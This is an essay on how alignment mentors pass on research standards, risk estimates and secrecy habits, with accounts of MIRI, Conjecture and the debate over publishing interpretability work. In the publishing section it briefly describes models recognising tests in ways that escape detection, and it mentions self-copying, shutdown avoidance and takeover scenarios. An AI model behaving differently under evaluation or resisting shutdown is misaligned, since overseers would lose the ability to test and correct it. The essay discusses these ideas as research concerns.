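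In *Publish or perish*, Krueger urged researchers to make their work legible to academics. One commenter replied that aiming at a machine-learning conference could halve the useful work on some projects, or do worse if it influenced which projects people chose. Byrnes, a former physicist who works on alignment, thinks academic reviewers often reward the wrong things, especially novelty, fashionable topics and visible effort. He cites an idea that Abram Demski explained in a couple of sentences on a blog in 2018. A few months after Byrnes read it, a DeepMind group published 36 pages making basically the same point. Byrnes concedes that the longer version added something, but thinks that Demski's sentences would have helped most readers at least as much and that no journal would have taken them. A weaker example was his suggestion that a 22-page paper by Rohin Shah and others could have been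 a nice little blog post. He apologised after Shah said that a post would hardly have been shorter.

He also describes seeing these standards at work as a doctoral student. His adviser led a group working on multiferroics, a class of materials that was fashionable at the time, as were solar cells. The adviser put some multiferroics under a lamp and found that they produced electricity. The effect was weak and had little practical promise. But Byrnes co-authored two papers related to the idea that now have about 600 and 1,700 citations, and everyone involved got funding and promotions. A student in that group could learn what success looked like without anyone explaining it. Byrnes thinks people generally notice such a standard only when they rebel against it, and the same would apply to someone who had learned to write for upvotes.

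The evidence on sparse autoencoders doesn't clearly favour either side. Nanda's team posted its negative results on a forum because it didn't think they would make a good paper, and Marks objected in the comments. But ICML accepted a similar negative result, so reviewers don't always require positive ones. Two of the sharpest challenges to trusted methods were the random baselines, from a group with members at HSE University in Moscow, and the critique of scheming research, from a government institute. That is some reason to write for people outside the community.

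In 2026 a group announced *An Alignment Journal*, arguing that individual reviewers have too little incentive to do work that benefits everyone. The journal will pay reviewers, and one reviewer of each accepted paper will write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and caveats. These summaries could teach newcomers a good deal about how experienced people read. An organiser said that accepting papers based on their design, before anyone knows the results, was a low priority because foundational and conceptual work seemed less prone to publication bias than experimental psychology. That is plausible for proofs, but less so for experiments on models, where researchers can try many features and report the best one. Any journal will also have to cope with AI agents that can now produce a mediocre paper with almost no human effort, a problem Raffel describes in *Three Machine Learning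 Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*. Length and polish are therefore weaker evidence of care than they used to be.

### Whether mentors changed their standards

Researchers' written advice has changed. By December 2024 Chan no longer actively recommended his own post, because the field had moved towards experiments. He thought the main cause was faster AI progress, which had made many of the conceptual questions of 2022 testable. Research on dangerous capabilities, which could start with pasting a prompt into a chatbot, had also grown. Anthropic had become a central employer, and newcomers knew it hired people who could produce results quickly. Nanda and Perez were also giving similar advice by then. None of these causes involves a mentor discovering that an old standard had misled them.

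The change after the disappointment with autoencoders looks more like a response to evidence. One participant in the exchange with Marks concluded that every new project should include strong baselines, and that people should get excited only when interpretability helps with problems the baselines can't solve. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda told an audience why his team had turned to proxy tasks.

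These are statements by people who mentor or publish advice, and nobody seems to have measured whether mentees now hear different questions in meetings. A rough test would be to compare the share of interpretability papers by MATS fellows that checked their method against a simple or random baseline before 2025 with the share since then. If the share rose faster among fellows whose mentors had publicly changed their minds, the mentors would be a likely cause. If it rose equally for everyone, the fellows may simply have read the same papers.

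## How pessimism and optimism about catastrophe are passed on

A newcomer who wanted to adopt an experienced person's view of AI risk would find that those views vary widely. In the February 2026 survey of people attending a summit for the field's leaders, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, and the middle half of the 59 answers ran from 14% to 50%. If a programme picked its mentors from this group at random, then in about one pair of fellows in eight, one fellow's mentor would put the risk at 14% or below and the other's at 50% or above (2 × ¼ × ¼).

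Attendees also estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Dates seemed to matter more for which work people wanted done. Those who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on preventing AI systems from taking over, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to take over.

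Some readers doubted that these were the views of the field's leaders. One said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, which the critic guessed covers about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also circulated memos by prominent people, some of which promoted human takeover as a priority concern, and then presented the poll as evidence of agreement. An organiser accepted the point about invitations, at least for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less effect because attendees' votes soon decided which ones got attention and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. Another reader pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far away rarely become AI safety leaders.

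The memos could have influenced answers about priorities more easily than estimates of risk. Many people with low estimates were probably not invited. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median AI researcher put the chance of a similar outcome from AI at 5%, with no time limit. But a newcomer to alignment is more likely to meet mentors like the summit's attendees than average AI researchers. Even though the attendees were chosen partly for agreement, their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

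A percentage also leaves out most of what a mentor believes. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, because many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations". Seven accepted, to some degree, the story that a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. One of those two, Alex Turner, thought an AI would take over only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of takeover at around 1% and worried more about permanent extreme inequality, at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that once banks and courts relied on AI systems that couldn't follow social rules, people would stop trusting these institutions and withdraw from them, as in a bank run.

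Several others had no definite story, and McLean often had to push people to describe anything concrete. Holly Elmore was worried because she knew of no good reason why AI couldn't cause a disaster. Someone who worked beside her could pick up a strong sense of danger without ever hearing a scenario. (Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available for an interview, so some of the most pessimistic views are missing.)

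### Picking up an outlook without an argument

Nobody can yet tell a good forecast of catastrophe from a bad one, and even the outcome might not help much. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, a mentor who put the risk at 5% will have given that outcome a 95% chance, and a mentor who put it at 40% will have given it 60%. The outcome would favour the first estimate by less than 1.6 to 1. A mentee who starts with a mentor's estimate could keep it for a whole career without seeing evidence that forces a correction.

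The rest of the explanation is more speculative. Numbers may act as anchors. A mentee who hears "30%" in the first week might later think hard about the question and end up at 25% or 40%, while someone who first heard "3%" might weigh the same considerations and end up at 5%. Psychologists have found anchoring in many kinds of estimates, but nobody appears to have tested it on mentees' views of AI risk.

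Mentors can also reveal an outlook through jokes and plans, as Daniel's mentor did by saying "if we're still around". A mentor might seem pessimistic for turning down a five-year grant and answering messages at midnight, while another might seem optimistic for telling a fellow that it would be fine to finish a doctorate first. A fellow could easily misread such signs, since the first mentor may dislike the funder and sleep badly. The idea that mentees draw conclusions from these signs is also conjecture, because no study seems to have recorded what mentees notice and whether their estimates of the risk then change.

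### Whom people say they defer to

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey on whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about AI timelines, meaning how soon very capable AI will arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondents' own inside view and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on timelines. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else.

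The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, each named at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Giving more points to first choices changed the order slightly but not the overall result. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, and counted them as a single cluster in one version of the results. A respondent who deferred to all three was therefore relying on fewer than three independent opinions.

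Anyone could answer the survey, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much they must think about a borrowed view before it counts as their own. One commenter suspected that some people couldn't admit, even to themselves, that they had no inside view, and suggested describing the results as whom people *claim* to defer to.

One respondent later had this doubt. They couldn't remember whether they had written "inside view", but thought they might have been too eager to claim one. They actually had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions that came at least as much from the people around them as from evidence. Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo had said five to seven years, and in the respondent's words, "the vibes have trickled down to me". The respondent thought they would have given these forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first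 time. This is the clearest available description of somebody absorbing a number from the people around them, but it comes from one person and is about timelines rather than the risk of catastrophe.

Sam Clarke, who helped run the survey, had worried about this when he advertised the survey. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), he wrote that he suspected people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. The community could then become too confident by hearing the same views repeated, and the people who talked to each other most could converge for no good reason. He suggested that people say where a forecast came from. Someone could say, for example, that they had put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and didn't know whether they accepted its assumptions. He thought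 the same habit would improve discussions of p(doom).

A commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, these people said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those sources, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Deferring had worked well here, but these people's views were not a dozen separate judgements.

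Asking for reasons doesn't always solve the problem. Another commenter argued that when someone gives technical reasons for an AI timeline, listeners may believe they are responding to the reasons when they are really using them as an excuse to defer. Listeners also hear only the arguments the speaker chose to mention. Clarke, however, wrote in another exchange that someone who finds an argument persuasive isn't deferring.

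A mentee could test whether their risk estimate rests on the mentor's reasons or just on trust in the mentor by imagining that one of the reasons turned out to be false. Suppose a mentor gives three reasons for a 40% risk, and the mentee adopts the same figure. If the mentee would still say 40% without the most important reason, the estimate probably rests on trust in the mentor, unless the other two reasons are strong enough by themselves. In that case, the mentee should be able to explain why they are.

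### Borrowing a view in order to work

Deferring to others can be a sensible way to begin. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls being told to form an inside view when he was entering the field. He thought this meant he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help. This was so stressful he almost gave up. Instead he took a year out, did three internships on quite different kinds of research, and then joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah. His views developed gradually as he worked, and he still noticed places where he was confused or deferring.

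Nanda gives a toy example of why a researcher might adopt somebody else's view completely. Suppose ten good safety researchers all believe different things. All things considered, he should give each view a 10% chance of being right. But he would get much more research done if he picked one researcher at random, adopted that person's views in full and worked on their agenda. He thinks this gives better results on average than hedging between them, even if only one of the ten is right. He describes the mentor's role as lending the mentee a conceptual framework for everyday decisions, which the mentee slowly absorbs and adds to.

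It may be hard to keep a borrowed view separate from a belief, though. A fellow who spends a year acting as if deception were the main danger, among people doing the same, has to make an effort to remember that they first gave this view a 10% chance of being right. Nanda tries to distinguish what he believes from his own reasoning from what he believes after taking other people's views into account, and he makes his big decisions on the second. A fellow could do the same for risk by saying, "10% from arguments I can defend, 30% once I allow for my mentor's view." A listener who already knows the mentor's view should update only on the 10%.

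He draws this distinction partly to avoid a cascade of deference. If he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters, Bob may doubt Alice alone but be persuaded by the two of them, and Charlie then sees three people who believe it. He advises people who introduce others to the field to pass on the habit of forming views more than the views themselves, and to say which of their beliefs are controversial and where they are deferring to others.

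Someone can explain a risk in detail and still defer to others on much of it. Nanda at first thought that advanced AI was scary because intelligence was important and smart people were worried. Later he could explain how training might produce a system with its own goals and a reason to seek power. But he still relied on others for the claims that such AI would arrive, that deep learning would produce it, and that systems of this kind were possible. A mentee who can repeat a mentor's whole threat model may likewise have examined only one or two steps of it.

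When deciding whom to trust, he asks whether a person would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians usually would, but as far as he can tell, moral philosophers usually wouldn't. By this standard, a mentor deserves a fair amount of deference on how current models behave and much less on the probability of catastrophe.

Four of McLean's interviewees thought that people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, said there were probably "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring." Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because everybody was excited about it. When he spoke to McLean, people expected it to resemble a language model. Filan may have been too sceptical about language models, but a newcomer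 in either period could have adopted the prevailing view without noticing that there were others.

### Whether argument decides it

Perhaps this overstates the role of deference. Mentors may simply explain the arguments for and against catastrophe, and mentees may find some of them convincing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, gives this view some support. It concludes that they disagree less about morals than about causes, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are. People can argue productively about most of those. But the study covers only the reasons people gave in public, which, as it acknowledges, may not be the reasons that led them to their opinions.

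Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs about AI tend to come in two bundles. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could turn it off and that others overstated the risks. A second group expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The bundles are fairly loose, since Field included correlations as low as 0.25. Only about one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, so the survey provides little evidence about how alignment mentors differ from each other.

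Field also gave each expert one of four short readings, chosen at random. One was a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to show that any reading had an effect. The test was weak because the readings took under five minutes and only 87 people got past that stage.

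Live discussion had more effect on newcomers at the Harvard event described earlier. Among people who had heard only a little about the topic, estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points, and confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. The moderator also raised counterarguments, so these newcomers were responding to more than one side. But before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't. This counts slightly against the idea that exposure to the arguments determines someone's outlook, although arguments in both directions could have cancelled out.

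### Eight weeks of disagreement

If arguments determine outlook, the views of well-informed people who discuss them for long enough should move closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes such a discussion between specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

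Some of the same researchers then ran a smaller, more intensive project, which they report in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, fewer than a million people would be alive for the next million years.

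| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

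The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. That drop wasn't all due to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The definition of catastrophe may explain a little of it. One commenter thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, because an AI could take control and still leave many people alive. But when the researchers asked about an event that killed more than 60% of people within five years, the two groups' medians were still 32% and 1%.

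Other commenters objected that the sceptics were chosen for their scepticism, so it was hardly surprising that they stayed sceptical. The objection is fair when applied to how persuasive the arguments would be to an average superforecaster. A defender of the study replied that superforecasters in the earlier tournament, who had not been chosen for scepticism, hadn't changed their views much either. Another thought the sceptics could still have raised their estimates by a few points if a closer look had revealed flaws in their reasoning.

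The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would do most to change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. So a mentee probably won't be able to tell by 2030 whether the mentor was right about catastrophe.

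Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are self-reported, but scholars who disagree about an existing phenomenon can run a study together and see the result.

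One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new information, and less because people conform, but it couldn't separate the two explanations. The answers are also predictions of how people would react, not observed reactions. Still, if experienced forecasters expect colleagues whose reasoning they trust to influence them, a mentor probably influences a newcomer at least as much.

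The study shows that people can spend weeks on the same arguments, understand them, and still give estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100. Something besides the arguments must account for much of that difference. Mentors' arguments may still persuade mentees, who often have less settled opinions than the participants did and more reason to look up to the person making the argument.

### Assumptions that come before the number

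The two groups seem to disagree partly because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

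Small differences in that willingness can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps that must all hold. Someone who gives each step 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a risk of about 33% (0.8⁵). Someone who gives each step 60% gets about 8% (0.6⁵). The first estimate is about four times the second, even though neither person has found a mistake in the argument and both might call every step "plausible".

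Estimates of risk also depend on which outcome people think needs explaining. In summarising its own position, the concerned group wrote that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. A commenter noticed that the sceptics had left this out of their summary of the concerned position. Suppose survival depends on five safeguards, each with an 80% chance of working if the others do. The chance that all five work is again 33%, but this is now the chance of survival, so the risk of catastrophe is 67%.

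A mentor could pass on pessimism or optimism without ever giving a p(doom). If a mentor asks for the boring explanation at every meeting, a mentee may become suspicious of any long chain of reasoning, including one that ends in catastrophe. A mentor who always asks which safeguard would fail first may teach the mentee to assume that things go wrong unless someone prevents it. Both habits are reasonable in research, and a mentee could easily apply them to the future of humanity without deciding to. No one appears to have checked whether this happens.

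A programme could test whether mentors pass on their level of trust in long arguments by asking fellows, in the first and last weeks, how far they would trust a five-step argument about something unrelated to AI, such as the effects of a new tax. One commenter on the adversarial collaboration made a similar point about the concerned group, who might trust long arguments in general or only those for a conclusion they were attached to. If a pessimistic mentor's fellows came to trust the argument about AI more but the tax argument no more than before, they would have picked up the mentor's conclusion without the way of reasoning behind it.

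## Learning when to publish and when to keep quiet

A mentor who expects catastrophe soon has more reason to fear that a published result will speed it up, so mentees may pick up publishing habits along with an outlook on risk. A result meant to make AI safer can also help people build more capable or more dangerous systems. For example, a mentee might find the internal pattern that appears when a language model recognises a test. Evaluators could use it to check whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. But a company could also train its next model until the pattern disappears, and end up with a model that still recognises tests in a way nobody can detect. The mentee can post the result, send it to a few people or keep it private, with few written rules to guide the choice.

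Calculating whether to publish a result is harder than it looks. Suppose sending a private document to the ten people who work on the topic would provide 70% of the safety benefit, and posting the result publicly would provide the other 30%. If the worst outcome of posting would do 100 times as much harm as the full benefit does good, a 0.3% chance of that outcome cancels the extra 30% (0.003 × 100 = 0.3). Nobody can reliably tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.03% chance in a case like this, so the mentee will probably rely on the mentor's intuition.

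### What a mentee sees

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan sort the ways to share research by audience size. A private document goes to only a few trusted people, an arrangement they call the "floating google doc economy". A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum reaches more readers, a preprint more still, and a conference paper the most.

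A newcomer who reads everything a mentor has posted still can't tell what the mentor held back. Hobbhahn and Chan say that newcomers usually don't receive private documents, so a mentee may get access only through a mentor. The mentee can then see who else has access, whom the mentor asks before releasing anything, and which paragraphs are cut before a draft is posted. Daniel, the invented mentee whose mentor told him to show a prompt to four people, learned from that suggestion which kind of result to worry about and roughly how many people to tell.

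If a mentor doesn't explain why they left a result unposted, a mentee might assume it was out of caution, even if the real reason was that the result was dull or would take two weeks to write up. Nobody appears to have studied how alignment mentees learn these habits, although researchers in other sciences have compared advisers' and students' patenting and data sharing. The evidence in alignment consists of testimony and a few organisations' written policies.

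### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that its researchers were looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about alignment, and couldn't predict what else those concepts would make possible.

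Some ideas might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces single numbers with upper and lower bounds. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing an idea like that would be harmless. Others might resemble probability theory. People can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. It might take five or ten years to find out which kind of idea somebody had published.

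MIRI also thought that secrecy helped people think. Its researchers reported avoiding ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas could help build more powerful AI. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the policy, they would still have to assess an idea's danger before releasing it widely, but not before mentioning it to a colleague. These reports came from people who favoured the policy, and MIRI gave no figures. It acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

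Two years later, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the main undisclosed project had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he didn't know whether it failed because of how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still undisclosed by default, and MIRI warned readers that its public work didn't represent the whole. In 2023 MIRI shifted towards policy and public communication and expected to give research a lower priority. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion said the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

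The project might have failed even if MIRI had published its work, so its failure isn't much evidence against secrecy. But secrecy made the failure less useful to others. A theorist who wants to try something similar today can't read about which ideas MIRI tried and where each one failed, and would have to find someone who was there and is willing to talk.

### A mentor who kept his ideas back

Soares also mentored a small team at MIRI. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue with the LessWrong users Bird Concept and Raemon, Kwa describes working on the team from September 2022. Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Kwa says Soares withheld most of his specific ideas about how minds work because they were too close to insights that could make AI more capable. Soares thought good researchers could manage without these ideas, and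 that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share his. It was hard to tell the two apart, because members were there to absorb the way Soares thought, and almost anything they came up with might owe something to him. Before sharing an idea with an outsider, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas came from which. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything.

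When the team did talk to Buck, a researcher outside the project, he pointed out so many problems that hearing them earlier would have made Kwa leave earlier. Kwa came to think the team should have worked openly until they started getting impressive results, and only then gone private. That would make caution less of a burden for beginners, who seldom make a dangerous discovery in one step. It would work less well for a mentor's ideas, which may already be dangerous when the mentee first hears them.

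His teammates disagreed with parts of this. Jeremy Gillen found the security rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Peter Barnett was disappointed by the results but thought he had gained a picture of the alignment problem that people can't really get from MIRI's public writing. Soares replied that he had been reluctant from the start to give the team much personal attention and agreed to mentor them only intermittently. Some of Kwa's frustration may therefore have come from how little time Soares gave the team rather than from secrecy.

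Kwa also describes how the security rules affected what he could believe. Soares had argued that an AI may take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not. By the end of the project this seemed natural to Kwa, although he gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true. Because of the rules, he hadn't heard some of Soares's explanations for why it would happen. He could defer to Soares on those points or leave them open, but he couldn't examine them.

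### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

Jessica Taylor gives a harsher account of MIRI, where she worked from 2015 to 2017, before it announced its policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in the same social circle), she writes that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. Researchers weren't supposed to ask one another what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to tell an executive about their projects, and the executive could connect people doing similar work.

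Taylor says people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive because they thought serious public discussion might bring it sooner. She became afraid of criticising MIRI, and afraid that ordinary acts such as writing a blog post could destroy the world. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, and she believes MIRI's security policies contributed to it. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), adds that the policies hid the information people needed to judge whether the policies were necessary.

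Others disputed Taylor's account. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed her illness and several others mainly on a different social group and on drugs, though he admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all his points. Taylor answered that the group had been a small influence on her, and that she had taken psychedelics before she had much to do with its central figure. They disagreed largely about what made her ill, which is a separate question from what rules MIRI had.

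Soares thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misconstrued some of their conversations. His main example was a plan for using advanced AI, which he had offered as his best concrete idea, though he had little confidence that it would work. He replied to her follow-up in a comment that appears in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, calling many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

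These are recollections, published about four years after the events by people with reasons to care how readers judged them. The recollections can't show how common such experiences were at MIRI or what caused Taylor's illness. Her account of researchers not being told about each other's work has some support, since Kwa had also heard former employees complain about having to work without knowing the wider purpose. Whichever version is right, a junior researcher who can't see the secrets has to take somebody's word that they are worth keeping, as Taylor argued.

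### Conjecture's written rules

Most mentors leave their rules about secrecy unwritten. The AI company Conjecture tried to write such rules down in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022. The policy covered only information that could speed up the arrival of highly capable AI, and it assigned each project one of three levels. Only people on a written list could know about a *secret* project. A *private* project was open to particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture, and a *public* one was open to anyone.

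The policy justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21% (0.95³⁰). If each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. This assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why a company might keep secrets from staff it trusts.

Conjecture's infohazard policy required any new technical project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities to start out secret. Its examples of infohazards included code and techniques for training networks faster, and even the fact that Conjecture was interested in using a published technique for that purpose, because this could draw other people's attention to it. One infohazard coordinator knew about every secret and private project and settled doubtful cases. Anyone, including senior managers, who leaked information on purpose would lose their job.

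All members of a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree before it could be made public. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, among others, as the outsiders. The written procedure therefore left the hardest cases to the judgement of a few senior researchers, some of whom were also mentors. New employees could learn from it whom to ask, but it did not explain how those people would decide.

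Under the policy, people on secret and private projects were also supposed to share information by word of mouth where possible. This makes a leak less likely. It is also a deliberate way to create what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people can learn only by knowing the right person.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

By 2023 some interpretability researchers worried that their findings were helping others build better models. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers on improving AI that were mainly motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Both papers' authors confirmed this. One result was H3, a new design for language models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says the papers it examined probably won't bring powerful AI much closer, but treats the case as a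 warning and concludes that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. Commenting on the study, Chan said that concern about H3 had helped prompt his post with Hobbhahn, but that the case shouldn't change anyone's mind much either way.

The case for openness is strong. If alignment is hard, solving it will probably take many people working together, and newcomers can't build on documents they never see. Publishing also gets researchers jobs, draws outsiders into the field and exposes work to criticism. People who know they will publish tend to check their findings more carefully. When Hobbhahn and Chan wrote, interpretability had contributed to very few improvements in AI capabilities. Most improvements had come from broad insights and trial and error.

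The first argument for caution is that nobody can unpublish a result. Most machine-learning researchers work on making systems more capable, so a popular paper will reach many more of them than it will alignment researchers. If a company trains its models against a published test for deception, the test may stop working. Interpretability research has had little effect on capabilities so far, but that may change, because tools good enough to make AI safer may also be good enough to make it more capable.

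Mentors can learn little about when to publish from their own record if, as Hobbhahn and Chan expect, a few findings do most of the good and most of the harm. Suppose one result in 50 does serious damage. A mentor who has published 20 results still has a 67% chance of a clean record (0.98²⁰). If only one in 1,000 does damage, the chance is 98%. A clean record is therefore less than 1.5 times as likely at the safer rate. A cautious mentor learns even less from experience, since nobody finds out what an unpublished result would have done.

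Hobbhahn and Chan proposed *differential publishing*, in which researchers first show risky work to a few trusted people and publish low-risk work widely. They thought a new theory of how networks store information would be riskier than another example of a known mechanism. They advised anyone unsure to ask someone more senior, but said people doing a first project without a mentor shouldn't worry much.

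But the senior researchers they consulted disagreed. Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought that research which could directly cause harm if published was mostly not worth doing. He found that newcomers worry far too much about causing such harm. Stephen Casper also thought it was often better to avoid such work than to do it in secret. Soares would have preferred a large community that shared findings freely among its members, kept them from the rest of the world and promised not to use them to make AI more capable. A newcomer who asks Nanda will probably publish, while one who asks Soares may not, so the choice of adviser can decide whether to publish before anyone looks at the result.

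In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter praised Anthropic's research on the circuits inside language models and was glad to have read it, but thought that publishing it had probably been harmful. Another replied that publishing it could attract many researchers who would go on to do excellent alignment work. The first commenter preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops. That would reduce the danger, but newcomers would depend even more on knowing someone who could get them invited.

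### What weapons laboratories suggest

Nuclear weapons laboratories have trained people in secret for much longer. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California for *Nuclear Rites* (1996). New scientists there could wait months outside the secret areas while investigators checked their backgrounds. Once they had clearance, they wore badges that showed where they could go, and learned not to discuss their work at home. Gusterson argues that these routines, besides protecting information, made newcomers feel that they belonged to a group apart and helped make them comfortable designing weapons.

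Something similar could happen to a mentee who gains access to a mentor's private documents. The documents may contain little that is dangerous, but being trusted with them is flattering, and a mentee may become less willing to question the people who shared them. This is only an analogy, since no comparable study of an alignment group exists.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers had computer programs that predicted how a bomb would behave, but the programs simplified the physics, and designers needed years of work with experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the predictions. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still needed about four years after the war to test their own version, partly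 because they were short of uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if laboratories stopped designing weapons and trained no apprentices, the skill would die with the people who had it, and their successors would have to reinvent it even if they had the documents.

A secretive alignment group could lose knowledge in the same way, and faster, because it may have few members and documents. If the people who worked on MIRI's undisclosed project move on without training anyone, their sense of which approaches looked promising and why they failed will be lost.

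The comparison with nuclear secrecy fails in other respects. Governments enforce nuclear secrecy with clearances and prison sentences, whereas Conjecture relied on non-disclosure agreements, dismissal and damage to people's reputations. A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium and factories, but someone who copies a trained AI model can run it without understanding how its makers built it. The loss of human skill would therefore do less to "uninvent" dangerous AI than to uninvent the bomb. Until 1992, American bomb designers could also test their predictions by exploding a device. A theorist with a secret argument about superintelligence has no such test, and fewer people can criticize the argument than if it were published.

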